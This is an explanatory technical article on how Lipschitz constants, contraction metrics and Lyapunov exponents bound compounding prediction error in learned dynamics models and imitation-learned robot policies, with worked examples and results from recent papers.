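# Contraction and Lipschitz arguments for stable learned dynamics and closed-loop policies

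## What do "Lipschitz", "contraction" and "stable" mean here?

Computer-controlled machines such as drones and robot arms increasingly rely on neural networks to predict how they will move or to choose what they do next. Both kinds of network make errors. Each slightly wrong prediction becomes the starting point for the next, and after a few dozen steps the error has either grown large or stayed small. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the functions involved stretch or shrink distances. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A contraction is a function that shrinks every distance by at least a fixed proportion. Control theorists have long used both ideas to prove that a system settles down, and people who train robots on data now use them to work out how far ahead they can trust a learned model or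 controller.

### A drone, a model of it, and a policy

A drone makes a convenient example because its state fits in a short list. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, describe a quadrotor (four rotors, 1.3 kilograms) with eighteen numbers: three each for position, velocity and angular velocity, and nine for the rotation matrix that fixes which way the drone points. The action consists of the four motor forces, and a time step lasts a twentieth of a second. Physics supplies a true transition map f, which turns the current state and action into the next state:

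xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ)

Nobody can write f down exactly, because it depends on drag, motor lag, wind and changes such as a swapped propeller. A learned dynamics model is a function f̂ that approximates f. Engineers record many triples of state, action and next state, then train a network until its predicted next states are close, on average, to the recorded ones. The one-step error is the distance between f̂(x, a) and f(x, a).

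A policy π is a rule that picks an action from the state, aₜ = π(xₜ). Substituting the policy into the drone's dynamics gives the closed loop, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)), a single map from state to state. Running a system open loop means fixing the actions in advance and applying them whatever happens.

The same physical system can be unstable under one policy and stable under another. Suppose the state is a single number that evolves as xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + aₜ. With the action held at zero, any deviation from zero grows by a fifth at every step. Under the policy aₜ = 1 − 0.7xₜ, the closed loop is xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + 1, and the gap between any two trajectories halves at every step.

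### Inside the model, and out in the world

To plan more than one step ahead, a controller feeds the model's output back in as its next input, a process called a rollout. Rao and colleagues show that from the second step on, the model's input is the true state minus the error built up so far. No sensor reading enters to correct the prediction. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call the result the compounding error phenomenon and cite earlier observations of it outside their field, including 1972 work by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. The model may magnify or reduce each error when it makes the next prediction, so the errors do not simply add up. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a growth rate that includes the Lipschitz constant raised to the power of the number of steps.

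On the real drone, the policy receives a new estimate of the state at every step (from GPS, on the *SkyJEPA* drone), so old prediction errors never reach its input. The drone's physical displacement can still accumulate. A slightly wrong action leaves the drone a few centimetres from where it should be, and the policy picks the next action from there. The gap then closes or widens depending on whether the closed loop brings nearby states closer together or pushes them apart.

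Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to copy an expert's recorded actions, is especially exposed to this. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. The robot then sees something the demonstrations never contained, and a low error on the demonstrations is no evidence about what it will do. Covariate shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy meets when it runs. Demonstrations can also have faults. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) mentions human demonstrators who overshoot turns or hesitate, so that even a perfect copy performs badly.

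Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, define compounding error in imitation by comparing two quantities. The first is how far the imitator's actions lie from the expert's along the expert's own trajectories, which supervised learning can reduce. The second is the extra cost the imitator incurs when it runs alone. Error compounds when the second far exceeds the first, typically by a factor that depends on the number of steps. The usual remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), has the expert supply the right actions for states that the learned policy visits.

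Many controllers mix the two situations. The *SkyJEPA* controller draws 512 candidate action sequences, rolls each out for 15 steps (three quarters of a second), blends them with more weight on the best-scoring ones, executes only the first action, and starts again from the new state estimate. Rollout error can therefore grow for 15 steps before a measurement replaces it, and it can lead the controller to choose a worse action. Rao and colleagues therefore test prediction and flight separately.

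Robot policies that copy an expert often output several actions at once and carry them all out before the next observation (open-loop execution). *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that limiting compounding error, a common explanation for why this helps, was only part of the reason in its experiments. Whether the expert's actions depended on the past as well as the current state mattered more. When the expert reacted only to the current state, compounding error played a significant role only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations.

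### Distances, and maps that shrink them

Whether an error grows depends on how we measure it. The usual choice is the Euclidean norm, written ‖x‖, which puts the point (3, 4) at distance 5 from the origin. For a drone this choice is a little arbitrary, since it counts an error of one metre the same as an error of one radian per second. A weighted norm, √(xᵀPx) for a positive definite matrix P, changes how much each error counts relative to the others. Where the next state is random, Asadi and colleagues measure the distance between two probability distributions with the Wasserstein metric, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the true system jumps left or right by 1.0 at random, and the model by 1.1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1.

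The Lipschitz constant of a map f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair x, y. The map 3x + 1 has L = 3, and the sine function has L = 1. For a map that also takes an action, Asadi and colleagues apply the same action to both states and take the worst case over all actions. A map with L equal to 1 is a non-expansion, and a map of a space into itself with L below 1 is a contraction.

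Stefan Banach proved the basic theorem about contractions in 1922. Let a contraction map a space into itself, and let the space be complete, meaning that it has no missing points (the real line qualifies). Then exactly one point stays where it is under the map, and repeated application of the map leads to that fixed point from any start. The distance to it falls by at least the factor L at each step. For x → 0.5x + 1 the fixed point is 2, because 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2:

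| Step | Start at 10 | Start at −6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −6 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 |

The fixed proportion is essential. The map x → √(x² + 1) brings any two distinct points closer together but has no fixed point. Iterating from 0 gives 1, √2, √3 and so on, growing without bound. The map's slope approaches 1 as x grows, so no single factor below 1 works for every pair of points.

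### Jacobians, norms and regions

Nobody can check every pair of states for a neural network, so in practice people use the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, which describes how a tiny change in the state changes the output. For the map (x, y) → (0.5x + y², 0.5y), the Jacobian has rows (0.5, 2y) and (0, 0.5), so it varies with the state.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Its spectral radius is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. For a diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and 0.8, both are 0.8. For the Jacobian just given, at y = 1, both eigenvalues are 0.5, but the spectral norm is about 2.12. Repeatedly multiplying the vector (0, 1) by this Jacobian gives vectors of length 2.06, 2.02, 1.51, 1.00 and 0.63, and the length continues to fall towards zero. The spectral norm bounds the growth in a single step, while a spectral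 radius below 1 means that repeated multiplication eventually shrinks every vector towards zero.

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained networks to predict one step of linear systems of this triangular form, then rolled the networks out. The systems had three state variables, one chosen eigenvalue all along the diagonal, and random entries between −1 and 1 above it. For clearly stable systems, the error soon levelled off. The error got worse quickly as the eigenvalue approached 1, and above 1 it diverged too fast to plot. Much of the error in the stable cases came from the random effect of the actions, which changed from trajectory to trajectory and which no model could have learned. Setting the actions to zero cut the error roughly a hundredfold and left the shape of the curves much the same.

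The spectral radius is a reliable test of stability only when the same matrix acts at every step. Let A have rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and let B have rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Both have spectral radius zero, and applying either one twice sends any vector to zero. But alternating them, starting with B, takes (1, 0) to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8). A nonlinear system can grow in the same way even if every Jacobian along its path has spectral radius below 1, because the Jacobian changes with the state. The norm is never smaller than the spectral radius, and a norm below 1 at every step rules out this growth.

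A bound on the norm of the Jacobian gives a Lipschitz constant. If the norm is at most L throughout a convex region, the map turns each small piece of the straight line between two states in that region into a piece at most L times as long, so the outputs are at most L times as far apart as the inputs. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) states the version for the whole space, where the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm that the Jacobian attains or approaches.

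The straight line between the two points has to stay inside the region, which holds for every pair of points only if the region is convex. Without convexity the argument fails. For example, suppose a ring of inner radius 1 is cut along one side, and the map gives each point's angle around the ring, measured from the cut. The map's derivative never exceeds 1, but two points on opposite sides of the cut can be almost touching while their angles differ by nearly 2π. The set of positions around an obstacle is also not convex.

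A global Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of states, while a local one covers only pairs within some region. The map x² has no global constant, because its slope grows without limit, but between −0.4 and 0.4 its constant is 0.8. For real machines, a local constant is usually the best available, and it applies only while the trajectory stays in the region. On the interval from −1 to 1, the map x → 0.5x + 1 has constant 0.5, but Banach's theorem does not apply because the map sends 1 to 1.5, outside the interval. The map's fixed point, 2, is also outside the interval.

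Contact can rule out even a local Lipschitz constant. A state where a gripper just touches a cup and one where it just misses are nearly identical, but their successors are clearly different, so no finite constant bounds how much the gap between states can grow. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists such discontinuities among the reasons long open-loop rollouts are brittle in contact-heavy tasks.

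### What "stable" adds

An equilibrium x* (a state that the system maps to itself) is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

‖xₜ − x*‖ ≤ C ρᵗ ‖x₀ − x*‖

for every step t and, in the global version, every starting state. The map 0.5x + 1 satisfies this with x* = 2, C = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The triangular matrix with norm 2.12 also satisfies it, around zero, but only with C above 2, because it stretches some vectors before it shrinks them. A contraction allows no such overshoot and has C = 1. Whether a system contracts thus depends on the distance one uses. Weight the first coordinate at a tenth and the triangular matrix has norm 0.61. A distance in which a system contracts, possibly one that varies with the state, is a contraction metric.

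Contraction also compares trajectories with each other, whereas classical Lyapunov stability theory is usually about convergence to a point. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, stress that comparing trajectories suits systems whose target moves over time. For example, a drone flying a figure of eight has no equilibrium to settle into, but we can still check whether two flights along the same course converge.

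Simchowitz and colleagues use a definition of this kind that also allows for differing actions. A system is exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable if any two trajectories, with actions uₖ and u′ₖ, satisfy

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ C ρᵗ ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ C ρᵗ⁻ᵏ ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

with the sum running from k = 1 to t. The influence of the starting point fades exponentially, and so does the influence of each past action. The map 0.5x + u meets the condition with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5. Simchowitz and colleagues ask separately whether it holds for the dynamics alone (open-loop stability) and for the dynamics together with the expert's policy (closed-loop stability). The toy system 1.2x + a fails it on its own and satisfies it once the policy a = 1 − 0.7x closes the loop.

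Some papers use continuous-time models, which predict the rate of change of the state, ẋ = F(x). For these models, whether the Lipschitz constant of F is below 1 does not determine whether trajectories converge. The system ẋ = 0.5x has constant 0.5 and its trajectories diverge, while ẋ = −100x has constant 100 and its trajectories converge very fast. The relevant quantity is the one-sided Lipschitz constant, which keeps the sign of the slope and is 0.5 for the first system and −100 for the second. Davydov and Bullo show that if this constant is −c for some positive c, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), and c is the contraction rate. A discrete map that halves distances every 0.05 seconds corresponds to a rate of about 14 per second.

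## How fast can a one-step prediction error grow?

Start a learned model f̂ and the true system f from the same state and give both the same actions. Let eₜ be the distance after t steps between the predicted state x̂ₜ and the true state xₜ, so that e₀ = 0. Suppose the one-step error never exceeds ε, and f̂ has Lipschitz constant L in the state for every action. The next error is the distance between f̂(x̂ₜ, aₜ) and f(xₜ, aₜ), which differ in both the function and the input. To separate the two differences, insert f̂(xₜ, aₜ), the model's prediction from the true state, and apply the triangle inequality:

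‖f̂(x̂ₜ, aₜ) − f(xₜ, aₜ)‖ ≤ ‖f̂(x̂ₜ, aₜ) − f̂(xₜ, aₜ)‖ + ‖f̂(xₜ, aₜ) − f(xₜ, aₜ)‖

The first distance on the right is at most L eₜ, because the same function acts on two states eₜ apart. The other is a one-step error, at most ε. So

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L eₜ + ε

Starting from zero, this gives ε, then Lε + ε, then L²ε + Lε + ε. After T steps

e_T ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

Each one-step error picks up a factor of L for every step that follows it. The sum in brackets equals T when L = 1 and (L^T − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise. With ε = 0.01 the bound comes to:

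| Steps | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.100 | 0.159 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.200 | 0.573 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 11.6 |

When L is below 1, the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the rollout. At L = 1 it rises by ε per step. Above 1 it grows exponentially, and reducing the one-step error then helps very little. At L = 1.1, halving ε adds only about seven steps to a long rollout before the bound reaches the same value, whereas at L = 1 it doubles the length.

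If the starting state is wrong by e₀, for example because of a poor GPS reading, the bound gains a term L^T e₀. After 50 steps at L = 1.1, that term is about 117 times the initial error.

### Random transitions, and the smaller of two constants

Asadi and colleagues extended the recursion to systems whose next state is random. They describe a random transition as a random choice among deterministic functions, with probabilities that may depend on the action but not on the state. In a grid world, for example, the action "up" might move an agent up with probability 0.8, and left or right with probability 0.1 each. If the largest Lipschitz constant among these functions is finite, the collection is a Lipschitz model class. For the grid world that constant is 2, because a wall can stop one of two neighbouring agents while the other moves on, which doubles the distance between them.

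The error is now a distance between two probability distributions, and many common distances can ignore how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a model predicts jumps of 1.1 for the earlier system, which jumps left or right by 1.0. From a single starting point, the two distributions have no outcome in common. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, is therefore infinite. Total variation, half the summed absolute difference in probability, is 1, its maximum. Both would be the same if the model jumped by 50, while the Wasserstein distance would rise from 0.1 to 49.

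Asadi and colleagues also compared the three measures on 100,000 random problems with ten states each. When nearby states had similar rewards, the Wasserstein error tracked the model's error in predicting future reward better than the other two did. When rewards were random, it had no advantage, as expected, because distance between states then carries no information about reward.

Their theorem bounds the n-step Wasserstein error by Δ(1 + K + … + K^(n−1)), where Δ is the largest one-step Wasserstein error and K is the smaller of the model's and the true system's Lipschitz constants. The proof again uses the triangle inequality, with distributions in place of states. The intermediate point can be chosen in two ways. If it is the model's prediction from the true state, one term compares the model's outputs on two inputs, which brings in the model's constant. If it is f(x̂ₜ, aₜ), the true system's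 response to the predicted state, one term compares the true system's outputs on two inputs, which brings in the true system's constant. Both bounds hold, so K can be the smaller constant.

The two routes require the model to be accurate at different states. Using the model's Lipschitz constant requires a small one-step error at states the real system visits, which engineers can record. Using the system's constant requires a small one-step error at states the model reaches in its own rollout, where there may be no data. Asadi and colleagues avoid this distinction by assuming that the one-step error is at most Δ for every state and action, which no finite dataset can confirm. If that assumption held, a contracting physical system would keep rollout errors small even if the network's own constant were well above 1.

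The bound is tight for linear systems. If the true map multiplies the state by 1.1 and the model does the same and then adds 0.01, the gap after 50 steps is 11.6, the value in the table.

### From state error to reward error

A planner cares about states mainly because of the rewards they bring. The value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward n steps away multiplied by γⁿ for some discount factor γ below 1. Suppose the reward changes by at most R per unit of distance between states. Then for a fixed policy Asadi and colleagues bound the error in the model's value estimate by

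γRΔ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK))

provided γK is below 1. The condition is there because the state error at step n can grow like Kⁿ while its weight shrinks like γⁿ, and the sum is finite only if the shrinking wins. With γ = 0.95, R = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.79 for K = 0.8, 3.8 for K = 1 and 15.8 for K = 1.04. At K = 1.06 there is no bound.

To test whether limiting the constant helps, they capped the size of the network's weights at a value k. The cap limits the constant only loosely, since a layer with 32 inputs and weights of size at most k can still have a constant of 32k in the norm that takes the largest coordinate. They trained on 15,000 transitions of Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and 10,000 of Pendulum. For each cap they trained 20 models, kept the one with the median validation error, trained a policy inside it, and ran that policy in the actual environment. In both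 tasks an intermediate cap gave the best policies. An intermediate cap also worked best when they fitted five networks to points sampled from five curves. The formula suggests this result, because a tight cap shrinks K but also stops the network from fitting the data, which raises Δ.

Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, approach the reward error differently, starting from a contraction that holds for any dynamics. The share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state is a distribution, and it is the fixed point of an operator called the Bellman flow. This operator moves any distribution over states one step under the policy and the dynamics, then mixes the result with the initial state distribution, with weights γ and 1 − γ respectively. Moving two distributions one step never increases the total variation between them, so the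 Bellman flow shrinks it to at most γ times its previous value.

The rest is the recursion with γ in place of L. If one application of the model's operator shifts the real system's distribution by d, the model's own fixed point lies at most d/(1 − γ) away. For rewards between 0 and r, the error in total discounted reward is then at most

ε r γ / (1 − γ)²

where ε is now the average one-step error, in total variation, over the states the real system visits. That is a real improvement on a worst case over all states, because training directly reduces an average over the data. The square in the denominator remains. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trace this quadratic dependence on the horizon to the "simulation lemma" of Kearns and Singh from 2002, and give it as the reason some methods keep rollouts below about ten steps.

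Such methods use branched rollouts, which start the model from states the real system reached and run it for only a few steps. Fan and Ramadge represent the short length by a second discount factor β, smaller than γ, and one of the two factors 1/(1 − γ) becomes 1/(1 − β). With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.9, the multiplier on the model error drops from 9,900 to 900. The bound also gains a term β/(γ − β) times r, here 10r. This term remains even with a perfect model, because short rollouts weight states differently from long ones. It is not negligible, since the largest possible total reward is 100r.

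The bound also cannot be used to choose the length, because it keeps improving as β falls, even though at β = 0 the policy gets no information about the consequences of its actions. Fan and Ramadge chose a β of about 0.9 based on lengths of 2 to 26 steps that had worked in earlier experiments on simulated robots. They ran no experiments of their own.

For deterministic dynamics, Fan and Ramadge switch to the Wasserstein distance, because total variation counts any mismatch as 1, however small. The operator then contracts only if γη is below 1, where γ is the discount and η is a closed-loop constant equal to the system's sensitivity to the state, plus its sensitivity to the action times the policy's sensitivity to the state. The policy matters because an error in the state also leads to an error in the action. With a discount of 0.99, η can be up to about 1.01, and with a branched discount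 of 0.9, up to about 1.11. If the contraction fails but the model's constant is only slightly above 1, they can still show that a policy that does well on the real system also does well in the model, but an engineer who trains in the model needs the converse.

### Why the bound is usually far too large

The recursion assumes that at every step the error occurs at the worst state and in the worst direction, and that each new error adds to the old one in full. Real errors rarely meet these conditions. With L = 1, fifty errors of 0.01 that all point the same way add up to 0.5, but fifty with random signs typically add up to about 0.07. Direction also matters when a map stretches one coordinate and shrinks another. If it multiplies one by 1.1 and the other by 0.5, its Lipschitz constant is 1.1, and one-step errors of 0.01 give a 50-step bound of 11.6. If those errors occur only in the shrinking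 coordinate, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.02.

The bound is loose partly because it raises L to a power. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) from the previous section has spectral norm 2.12, and using L = 2.12 for 50 steps with ε = 0.01 gives a bound above 100 trillion. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead sums the norms of the matrix's powers, 1 + ‖A‖ + ‖A²‖ + ⋯, where the 1 accounts for the newest error. For this matrix the sum converges to about 9.2, so the error stays below 0.1. The powers of A describe exactly how errors propagate in a linear model, but a nonlinear model has a different Jacobian at every step, so there is no single matrix to take powers of.

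*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) shows that the estimated amplification per step can far exceed the actual growth of error in trained networks. The paper's models predict the states of 50 connected nodes, and it estimates amplification by multiplying the spectral radius of the graph's connection matrix by the norms of the network's layers. The estimates ranged from 8.7 for a simple chain to 224.9 for a graph in which every node connects to every other. Compounded over 32 steps, even 8.7 implies growth by a factor of about 10³⁰. Yet the median squared errors after 32 steps were between 0.00017 and 0.0005, and they had hardly grown since step 4. The estimates were also a poor guide to which rollouts would diverge. Rollouts diverged for five of the 21 pairings of graph and random seed, including all three for a graph with an estimate of 24.3, but never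 for the graph with an estimate of 224.9.

### The average rate: Lyapunov exponents

A Lipschitz constant records the worst single step. The Lyapunov exponent records the average over a long trajectory. Take a tiny displacement v of length 1 at the start, multiply it by the Jacobian at each state along the way, and measure how fast the result grows:

λ = limit of (1/n) ln ‖Jₙ ⋯ J₂J₁v‖ as n grows

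People usually quote the largest λ over all directions v. Nearby trajectories separate exponentially on average if it is positive and converge if it is negative. It cannot exceed ln L. For the two alternating matrices of the previous section, it is ln 2, which matches the doubling of the state at every step, even though each matrix has spectral radius zero.

The map x → 4x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1 is a standard example of the difference between the Lipschitz constant L and the Lyapunov exponent. Its slope has magnitude 4 at the ends of the interval and is zero in the middle, so L = 4, but for typical starting points the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, which means that small errors double each step on average. An error of one millionth typically takes about 20 steps to grow as large as the interval, while the Lipschitz bound allows this in as few as 10. At the typical rate, making the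 initial error ten times smaller delays this by only three or four steps.

For a learned model, the exponent comes from the network's Jacobians along a long rollout. Multiplying thousands of them together would overflow, and every starting direction would turn towards the fastest-growing one. The standard method, from 1980, therefore tracks a set of vectors, regularly makes them perpendicular and unit length again, and adds up the logarithms of how much they stretched between resets. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) applies this method to rollouts of 10,000 steps, drops the first 1,000 steps, and compares the result with the exponent of the system that produced the data.

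That comparison matters because a positive exponent is not always a defect of the model. *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals* (2026) points out that in a chaotic system two trajectories separate even if both follow the correct dynamics. A model that failed to reproduce this separation would be wrong. Over long horizons it therefore makes sense to predict the distribution of states, since nobody can predict the individual trajectory.

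*Certified World Models* (2026) computes exponents from the Jacobians of a publicly available pretrained model, uses them to forecast how long the model's predictions will hold, and checks the forecasts against measured divergence. The forecasts were too optimistic when expansion was weak, at exponents of about 0.05 to 0.09. In six of 15 cases the closed loop contracted and the method gave no forecast. Some of these loops did not diverge, as in a simulated finger-spinning task where 15 to 19 of 20 starts were still on track after 300 steps. In others the predictions failed after a median of 6 to 45 steps because the model's new errors were large. The exponent describes only how existing errors grow, not the new error ε that the recursion adds at each step. If ε is large, the total error can level off too high for the predictions to be useful, even when the model contracts.

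### Models that predict in a compressed state

In many recent models, an encoder network compresses the observations, such as camera images or half a second of sensor readings, into a shorter vector called the latent state, and a predictor moves that vector forward in time. The recursion also applies to these latent world models, with the encoded true trajectory replacing the true states. The errors are then distances between latent vectors. Bounding the position error in metres also requires the Lipschitz constant of the function that maps the latent state back to positions.

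Most of the 2026 papers that use the bound assume the constant L. *ATLAS* (2026) applies the bound to the worst error among a planner's candidate action sequences. *SJEPA* (2026) includes the initial error and adds that a compact formula for the dynamics does not guarantee that L is below 1. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) covers predictors that read several past latent states, and describes its constants as "not measured global properties of our models". For such predictors, L must cover the whole update, which shifts the stored history and appends the new prediction. The shift copies old entries unchanged, so L is at least 1 in the ordinary Euclidean distance, even when the predictor itself contracts strongly.

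*Koopman Dreamer* (2026) caps the main part of its constant by design, rather than assuming or measuring it. The linear part of its model consists of blocks that only rotate and scale, so its spectral norm equals its spectral radius. A term that multiplies state and action can still amplify errors, and the paper presents its bound as a local result.

*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses the bound to argue against feeding a model's predictions back into it. A one-step model used this way can produce "fake" inputs, states that cannot occur in reality, and must then predict from them. The paper instead trains separate functions for one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, each starting from the last true state. In the one-step model's bound on total reward over H steps, an error at step h counts H − h times because it affects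 every later step, whereas each of the multi-step model's errors counts once. In Cart Pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, over 100 runs with horizons of up to eight steps, the multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model and always took less than twice its total running time.

Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, predict a whole chunk of latent states in one call, and give another reason for doing so. Backpropagating through a rollout to train a policy multiplies the same closed-loop Jacobians that govern error growth, so the gradients can explode or vanish just as errors can. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that L above 1 is normal in chaotic systems and contact-rich manipulation, which makes direct prediction attractive there, but concedes that this "relocates" the difficulty. That seems right, because if one step stretches distances by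 a factor of 1.1, the 50-step map may stretch them by a factor of 117, and a network that predicts 50 steps at once has to learn that much steeper function.

Few papers measure error amplification in a latent model. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) estimates how much its rollouts expand over 20 steps, which avoids raising a one-step constant to the 20th power. It treats a value below 1 as only suggestive, because the estimate covers only the measured states. You et al. measured how strongly their predictor responds to a small push away from the training data and found a value of 10 to 11, with a one-step error of about 0.01. If 11 were the constant in the recursion, the error bound for their planner's five-step horizon would be about 160. Their planners still succeeded in 78 to 92 per cent of trials. *LeHami* (2026) measured the opposite fault, in which latent rollouts converge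 more than the true trajectories do.

### Measured rollout errors

Error growth can also be measured directly, without a Lipschitz constant. Rao and colleagues compared their latent quadrotor model with a network that predicts the drone's state directly. They divided each model's rollout error by its error when it receives the true state at every step, so a ratio above 1 means that feeding predictions back in increased the error. After 60 steps, or three seconds, the ratio was about 2.4 for the direct model and 1.4 for the latent one. The error added per step was also rising, reaching about 0.23 for the direct model and 0.11 for the latent one. Rising increments don't prove exponential growth, since a constant error in acceleration is enough to make the position error grow with the square of time. The paper reports no Lipschitz constant for either model.

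Two details limit what the ratio can explain. First, the direct model's ratio passed 1 only at around step 12, and the flight controller plans 15 steps ahead, so most of the measured compounding occurs beyond the controller's horizon. Second, most of the improvement in accuracy came from changing the readout. The direct model's average position error was 8.80 metres. The latent model reduced it to 5.56 metres with an ordinary network as the readout, and to 1.43 metres with a readout that integrates the equations of motion and learns only corrections to them.

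*SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several world models and found that errors grew exponentially in one of them, MoSim, which had relatively low errors over short horizons. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell during the rollout, probably because the object came to rest. The recursion allows this when the true system contracts, because most starting errors no longer matter once everything has stopped.

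Low prediction error, even over several steps, may be a poor guide to control performance. You et al. prove that if a planner picks the candidate plan with the lowest predicted cost, its true cost exceeds that of the best candidate by at most twice the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the candidates. The candidates include plans that lead to states the training data never covered, where the ε from the validation set does not apply. In a task where a robot pushes a block, three models trained with the same one-step loss had similar validation losses, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but success rates of 78, 84 and 92 per cent. Across all runs, the rank correlation with success was 0.024 for validation loss and 0.62 for a score of rollout accuracy on the states the planner could reach. The experiments used three random seeds per setting, and choosing models by the rollout score did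 not beat choosing them by success directly.

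## What does contraction guarantee?

The rollout bounds became so large because they use one fixed distance for every error and raise the worst one-step stretch to a power. In contraction theory, one instead looks for a distance in which neighbouring trajectories approach each other everywhere, then converts the result back into ordinary units. The control theorists Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine gave the theory its modern form in 1998, but Simpson-Porco and Bullo, in *Contraction Theory on Riemannian Manifolds*, trace the main ideas to the early 1950s. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, trace a closely related idea, once known as "extreme stability", to German work on forced oscillators.

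### Following a small displacement

Take a continuous-time system ẋ = f(x, t) and two trajectories that start a tiny displacement δ apart. The Jacobian J of f determines how the displacement changes:

δ̇ = Jδ

Now measure δ with a positive definite matrix M(x), which may differ from state to state, so that its squared length is V = δᵀM(x)δ. V changes because δ changes, and also because the trajectory moves to states where M is different. By the product rule,

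V̇ = δᵀ(Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM)δ

where Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory. Suppose that for some positive α, at every state,

Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM ⪯ −2αM

The sign ⪯ means that multiplying both sides by δᵀ on the left and δ on the right gives an ordinary inequality between numbers, for any δ. Hence V̇ ≤ −2αV, so V decays at least as fast as e^(−2αt) and the length √V at least as fast as e^(−αt). M is then a contraction metric, and α is the contraction rate.

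A damped spring shows why the choice of M matters. With mass, stiffness and damping all equal to 1, the position p and velocity v obey ṗ = v and v̇ = −p − v. In the Euclidean distance, where M is the identity, the left side of the inequality has rows (0, 0) and (0, −2). Two copies of the spring that differ only in position do not immediately approach each other, so no positive α satisfies the inequality. Simpson-Porco and Bullo add a term to M that couples position and velocity. If M has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the left side is exactly −M, so α = 0.5. This is the rate at which the spring's oscillations die out, and no metric with finite bounds gives a faster one.

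M was constant in the previous example, but the Gompertz growth law, ẋ = −x ln x, needs an M that varies with x. Here x is a population as a fraction of its final size, and it grows towards 1. Populations of 0.010 and 0.011 grow apart at first in absolute terms, because the slope of f at 0.01 is about +3.6, but their ratio moves steadily towards 1. Setting M = 1/x² measures gaps as percentages. Then 2MJ is −2(ln x + 1)/x² and Ṁ is 2 ln x/x². They sum to −2/x², which is −2M, so the system contracts at rate 1.

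To get from tiny displacements to any two trajectories, join the two starting states with a curve and let every point on it move under f. Each short piece of the curve shrinks at rate α in the metric, so the length of the whole curve does too. The distance between two states is the length of the shortest curve joining them, called a geodesic, and it cannot exceed the length of the moving curve. Starting from the shortest curve therefore gives

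distance at time t ≤ e^(−αt) × distance at time 0

with both distances measured by M. To return to Euclidean distance, let m̲ and m̄ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues that M has at any state. Lengths measured by M lie between √m̲ and √m̄ times Euclidean lengths, so

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ √(m̄/m̲) e^(−αt) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖

The factor √(m̄/m̲) limits the overshoot, meaning how much the Euclidean gap can grow before it shrinks. The spring's metric has eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5, so the factor is about 1.73. For the Gompertz law, with populations between 0.1 and 10 times the final size, the factor is 100.

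Tsukamoto and colleagues also prove a converse, that a suitable M exists if all tiny displacements decay exponentially. One can construct M by evolving a matrix along each trajectory so that V decays at a chosen rate. This requires the Jacobians along every trajectory, so it is of little help to an engineer looking for a metric.

### The same condition for one-step maps

For a model that predicts the next state, the condition is

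JᵀM(xₖ₊₁)J ⪯ ρ²M(xₖ)

where J is the Jacobian of the one-step map and ρ is below 1. The metric at the old state measures the displacement before the step, and the metric at the new state measures it afterwards. If M = ΘᵀΘ, where Θ is a matrix that rescales the coordinates, the condition is equivalent to Θ(xₖ₊₁)JΘ(xₖ)⁻¹ having spectral norm at most ρ.

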